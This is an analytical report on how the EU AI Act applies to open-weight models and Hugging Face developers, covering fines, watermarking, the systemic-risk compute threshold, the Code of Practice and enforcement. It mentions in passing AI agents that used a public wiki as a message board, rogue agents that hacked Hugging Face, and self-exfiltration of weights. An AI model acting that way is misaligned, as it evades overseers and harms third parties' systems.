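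The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €200,000 risks a fine of at most €6,000.

According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the code's drafters suggested in the first draft that open-weight models carry marks encoded in the weights during training. The final version is less strict about marking the model itself, and the law firm PLMJ describes building a watermark into the model as a recommendation. The European Commission also only encourages model providers to do this, where it is proportionate and feasible.

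A practical reason to follow the recommendation is that anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave out a marking step that comes after generation, while a mark produced by the model itself remains when another developer builds an application on the model. That developer may rely on the model's mark but must still show that it meets the legal standard.

Model providers can sign the code's first section even though Article 50(2) doesn't bind them. The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories includes Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, all of which have released open-weight models, but not Hugging Face.

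### What developers on the Hub actually document

The 2024 guide reassured developers that many of the practices the Act requires were already common in open source. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) provides the broadest evidence so far on what people on the Hub write about the Act. The researchers collected the public repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after Article 50 and the Commission's power to fine GPAI providers took effect. They searched the repositories' cards, discussions and commit messages for the Act's name, abbreviation and number.

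Two of them then independently read and labelled every match, agreeing on 96% and settling the rest by discussion. They discarded many matches, often because "aia" is also the code for the Arosi language. Of about 4.2 million cards, 1,394 (0.033%) contained a relevant mention.

| Repository type | Cards searched | Cards with a relevant mention | Of these, statements about compliance or responsibility |
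|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 2,012,244 | 1,012 | 955 |
| Datasets | 731,062 | 211 | 116 |
| Spaces | 1,454,679 | 171 | 57 |

Most of the statements were a sentence or a paragraph long. Some owners declared that their work complied, and others passed responsibility to users in the EU. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that the statements are more about who is responsible than about how anyone complies. Nine cards argued that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. The owner of one of these cards treated the Commission's indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP as if it were in the Act.

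Only 41 discussion threads mentioned the Act in a relevant way. Fifteen of them alleged a violation, but one user had opened ten of those. In another thread, the owners of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said they had deprecated both models partly in anticipation of the Act's requirements.

The 0.033% figure is the share of public repositories that explicitly mention the Act in English, not the share that comply with it. The researchers acknowledge that the lack of a mention doesn't prove non-compliance. A developer could publish a copyright policy and a training summary without naming the Act. The denominator is a bigger problem, since it includes every fine-tune, narrow model and minimal-risk demo on the Hub, most of which probably trigger none of these duties. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues nevertheless see a large gap that "requires immediate action" and want Hugging Face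 to check repositories automatically. The study can't show how large the gap is, though templates and checks could well be useful.

Earlier audits, which Mojica-Hanke and colleagues summarise, test the guide's reassurance more directly because they looked at what the documentation contains. Kapitsaki checked 11,682 popular dataset cards against the Act's data rules for high-risk systems and found that only 3.47% described their source data. Because those rules are for high-risk systems, the omissions were not breaches in themselves, but a developer who trained on those datasets would struggle to fill in the second part of the template. Mamirov and colleagues scored 100 model cards and found that they usually gave technical details but largely lacked safety information.

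Yang and colleagues found documentation for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, but for only 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Stalnaker and colleagues found that only 37.8% of models on the Hub declared a licence in machine-readable form. A GPAI model with no licence can't benefit from the open-source exemptions.

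## Models with systemic risk, the Code of Practice and Hugging Face's position

Most people who publish on the Hub will never train a model with systemic risk, but the category matters to them because the Act's exemptions for open models don't apply to it. Hugging Face has also disagreed most openly with the people writing the rules over this category.

### The threshold

Under Article 51, a GPAI model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The 3-billion-parameter model in the earlier example used a fiftieth of that. A dense model trained on the same 11 trillion tokens would need about 150 billion parameters to reach the threshold.

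In its 2024 guide, Hugging Face writes that models with systemic risk are "today defined as" those above this figure or with high-impact capabilities. But exceeding the figure only creates a presumption, which a provider can contest. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

Developers have to count more compute towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk than towards the lower GPAI threshold. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines include compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. Evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a parent model that the developer distils into a smaller one don't count. A distilled open model could therefore be very capable and still fall well below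 the threshold, which is one reason the Commission's power to designate models as having systemic risk matters.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the classification

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. Developers plan their computing time in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. The notification can therefore be due before the model exists. It must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the estimation method. The 2024 guide mentions the duty to notify but omits the two-week deadline.

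The guide also explains that developers can argue that their model poses no systemic risk, and that if the Commission rejects the argument, the model "will be designated" and "will need to comply with further obligations". On the Commission's reading, the duties start earlier than this wording suggests, when the model acquires high-impact capabilities, and contesting the classification doesn't suspend them. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the provider.

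The provider must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, that "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. Safeguards don't help its case, because the Commission considers that a well-protected model still has systemic risk. An open developer's best argument is probably that the leading models have become more capable. The Commission doesn't tie high-impact capabilities to a fixed level, so a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP that performs far below the current leaders has a stronger case than it would have had in 2023.

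*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads Article 51 to mean that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not enough, and that the model must also pose a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65), with a significant impact on the EU market. This gives providers another argument, which could help those whose model is capable but has few users. The argument would be harder to make for a model with open weights, since nobody can say in advance how far they will spread.

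### The duties above the threshold

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four further duties, all of which are harder to apply, or work differently, when the weights are public.

| Duty | What the provider must do | What changes once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test the model, including with adversarial testing | The tests need to allow for users who remove the safeguards |
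| Risk mitigation | Assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life | The provider can't alter copies that people have already downloaded |
| Incident reporting | Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay | The provider sees little of what happens on other people's machines |
| Cybersecurity | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | Nobody needs to steal the weights, so protection matters most before release |

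Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health and disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Office also counts serious security breaches, including a model copying its own parameters out of the provider's systems. The German news article *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how OpenAI recently filed a report after its agents used a wiki in Graz as a message board. OpenAI was running those agents itself, but if someone else had run them on downloaded weights, the provider might never have found out.

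The 2024 guide misstates these duties. After listing the models above the threshold, it says that "obligations vary if they are open source or not". That is true of GPAI models in general, but the open-source exemptions do not apply above the threshold, so an Apache 2.0 licence removes none of the duties in Articles 53 to 55.

The guide's example of the "further obligations" is technical documentation, including evaluation results. But Article 53(1)(a) already requires this of every GPAI provider unless the open-source exemption applies. The guide names none of the four duties in Article 55.

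### How many models, and whether any is open source

The guide, citing a Stanford study, counts eight models from seven developers above the threshold in August 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the compute used to train AI models, has since listed 33, the newest from mid-2025, and could not rule out another 22. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, and its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The list therefore gives only a rough idea of how many models exceed the threshold and can't replace a provider's own records.

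The number of models with systemic risk is growing. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold within months. The Commission can raise the threshold, and experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

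In August 2025, Hugging Face and its partners knew of no open-source model in this class, although there were already open-weight ones. Epoch AI's list includes Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Llama's licence fails the Act's test for open source. Nvidia released Nemotron under its own licence, which would need checking for restrictions on use.

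The strongest recent candidate is Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026. According to *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE Group, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, and independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks. If a twentieth of those parameters were active for each token, training on about 12 trillion tokens would take it past 10^25 FLOP. This calculation is only an illustration, and Chinese laboratories have good reason to economise on compute because US export controls have limited their access to advanced chips, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes.

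A model ranked that high might have high-impact capabilities regardless of its compute. Kimi K3 is therefore probably a systemic-risk model with open weights, though it is less clear whether its licence counts as open source. The licence does not affect Moonshot's duties as a provider, because systemic-risk models do not qualify for the open-source exemptions under any licence.

### The Code of Practice

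Providers can show they meet their duties by following the Code of Practice for GPAI models. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and companies, researchers and civil society groups commented on successive drafts until the final version appeared in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all GPAI providers, and its chapter on safety and security is for those whose models have systemic risk. An exempt open-source provider mainly needs the copyright chapter, since the Act waives the documentation that the transparency chapter covers.

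The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the Open Source Definition, explains in *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules* that early drafts of the Code required acceptable use policies and bans on certain uses. An open-source licence has to allow any use, so developers would have had to choose between the Code and their licence. After the organisation and its allies complained, the chairs made the policies optional in the third draft and exempted open-source developers from having to ban certain downstream uses.

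The safety chapter also sets requirements for how a provider is organised. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers Commitment 8, which requires signatories to allocate four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people responsible must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A volunteer project would probably have to create departments to take on these roles, which a large company can assign to existing ones, although the report does take the principle of proportionality into account.

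Signing the Code of Practice has practical advantages. The European Commission says it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and it may treat their commitments as a mitigating factor when setting a fine. A signatory that opts out of a chapter loses these advantages for that chapter. Signing doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, which only harmonised standards can provide.

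Providers that don't sign the Code must report their measures to the AI Office and show by other means that they comply. As with the labelling code, they may have to compare their measures with the Code's and can expect more requests for information. In this case, those include requests for access to their models. Answering such requests could be more work for a small team than following the Code.

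*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on governing open-weight models, reports that the open-weight developer Mistral has committed to the Code. Hugging Face took part in drafting the Code and is the provider of SmolLM3, but it is unclear whether it signed.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can request information from GPAI providers, evaluate their models, order them to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a small developer is therefore €15 million, although a fine close to that would be hard to justify as proportionate.

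Cornelißen points out that providers also risk a fine for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before ordering measures, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with the provider, who can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission had contacted those that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions. Open-source providers must also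 comply with copyright rules and publish a training-data summary, so they could receive such requests too.

The Commission did not name the recipients. When Euractiv asked Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, neither replied immediately, so it is unclear whether any open-model provider has received a request. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from that month urging the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. This suggests that the Commission had not yet taken any of these steps against a provider.

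Its capacity is also limited. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. The unit is unlikely to prioritize small open-source providers.

### What Hugging Face asked for

Hugging Face tried to shape the Act before it published its guide for developers. In 2023 it signed the position paper *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* with Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, LAION and Open Future. The coalition objected to a European Parliament draft that would have required all developers of "foundation models", the term then in use, to run a quality management system and keep documentation for ten years. EleutherAI, which trains open language models, had spent nearly three years as a volunteer group with no legal entity, and nobody in such a group could have taken on those duties.

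The coalition mainly argued that openness lets outsiders find problems. When the Lensa app turned women's photos into sexualised pictures, a reporter could search the open dataset used to train its image model and find images that encouraged this. Closed systems had similar biases, but outsiders couldn't trace the cause. This is a good example, but it supports open data more than open weights, and the Act's exemption doesn't require open data.

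The coalition asked for basic duties for all foundation models, and heavier ones only for models in commercial deployment or above a threshold. The final Act has a similar structure, but it is more lenient on technical documentation, which the coalition included in the basic duties and the Act does not require from exempt open-source providers. The coalition also asked that uploading a model to a public repository not count as placing it on the market, but the Commission has since decided that it does.

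Ten days after publishing the 2024 guide, Hugging Face criticised the first draft of the Code in *Systemic Risks in the First CoP Draft Comments* (2024). It complained that the draft's list of systemic risks favoured "remote and unlikely hazards" that large developers had already chosen to study. It wanted more attention to ordinary failures at scale, such as faulty AI-written code causing an outage like the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, which disrupted businesses worldwide. It also argued that small developers depend on shared, tested methods, which did not exist for speculative risks.

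Its *Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft* (2025) were more specific. The draft required developers to assess four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Hugging Face accepted cyber offence as concrete and measurable. It called the other three "an impossible challenge" for open developers and proposed moving them to an optional list, but the final Code kept all four.

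Later events have weakened one part of this argument. In March 2025, Hugging Face described loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. In July 2026, rogue OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. The incident also fits the cyber category that the company had accepted, and it isn't evidence about CBRN weapons or manipulation. The complaint about missing methods has held up better, since the Commission is now asking about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

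Hugging Face also doubted the drafters' estimate that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk models, because small teams were catching up by building on open work. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers, so the estimate was reasonable for mid-2025. If the forecasts of model numbers are right, the estimate will soon be too low.

Hugging Face wanted stricter transparency rules. It criticised the third draft of the Code of Practice for giving only the authorities information about energy use, personal data and some evaluations, and for discouraging developers from sharing evaluation results. This suggests that the company was not simply campaigning for lighter regulation.

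Hugging Face nevertheless has a commercial interest in these rules. Its business depends on people publishing models on the Hub, which grew from about 250,000 models in 2023 to more than 2 million in 2026, so rules that deter uploads would hurt it. Rules that demand documentation suit it better, because it supplies the model cards and other tools that the 2024 guide recommends. Trevelin co-wrote both the guide and the company's response to the first draft of the Code. The guide invites readers to "get involved" in the consultations but does not mention that Hugging Face was already taking part.

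### The case against the exemptions, and for wider ones

Some critics think the exemption rewards "open-washing", which means calling a model open while withholding what people would need to study or use it freely. The Open Source Initiative applies the word to Meta's Llama. The Commission's licence test has removed much of the incentive, since Llama doesn't qualify. But a company can still publish weights under Apache 2.0, keep its training data secret and be exempt. The Commission answers that such a company must still publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. These requirements protect rightsholders better than they help researchers, who can't search a summary the way the reporter searched Lensa's training data.

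A more serious objection is that nobody can recall open weights. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that the Act already covers foreign developers of powerful open models, but that borders don't stop people from downloading the files. It estimates that open models match a new frontier capability within about six months. If the Commission ordered a recall, Hugging Face could take the repository offline, but copies on other servers and private machines would remain.

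According to *Beyond the Binary*, the Code puts more weight on safeguards before an open release because developers can hardly monitor misuse afterwards. But users can remove safeguards with a little fine-tuning. To become the new provider of Llama 3.1-405B, someone would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it, and removing its refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The original provider therefore remains responsible for foreseeing such changes, but can do little about them after release.

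Defenders of open release can fairly reply that the incidents that alarmed Brussels in 2026 involved closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that outside researchers can examine open models more thoroughly. But a dangerous open model still cannot be withdrawn after release. This is an objection to releasing the most capable weights at all, and narrowing the exemption would not address it, because the exemption already ends at the systemic-risk threshold.

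The exemption is also arguably too narrow. Training a competitive model is expensive, and a start-up that gives its model to academics but charges businesses loses the exemption, even if it publishes everything about the model. The 2023 coalition had praised other EU proposals for letting companies collaborate on open-source software without becoming subject to product rules. A company that loses the exemption can still release its model, and one with paying customers can usually afford the extra duties, but the cost is harder to bear for a small company that has just begun to charge.
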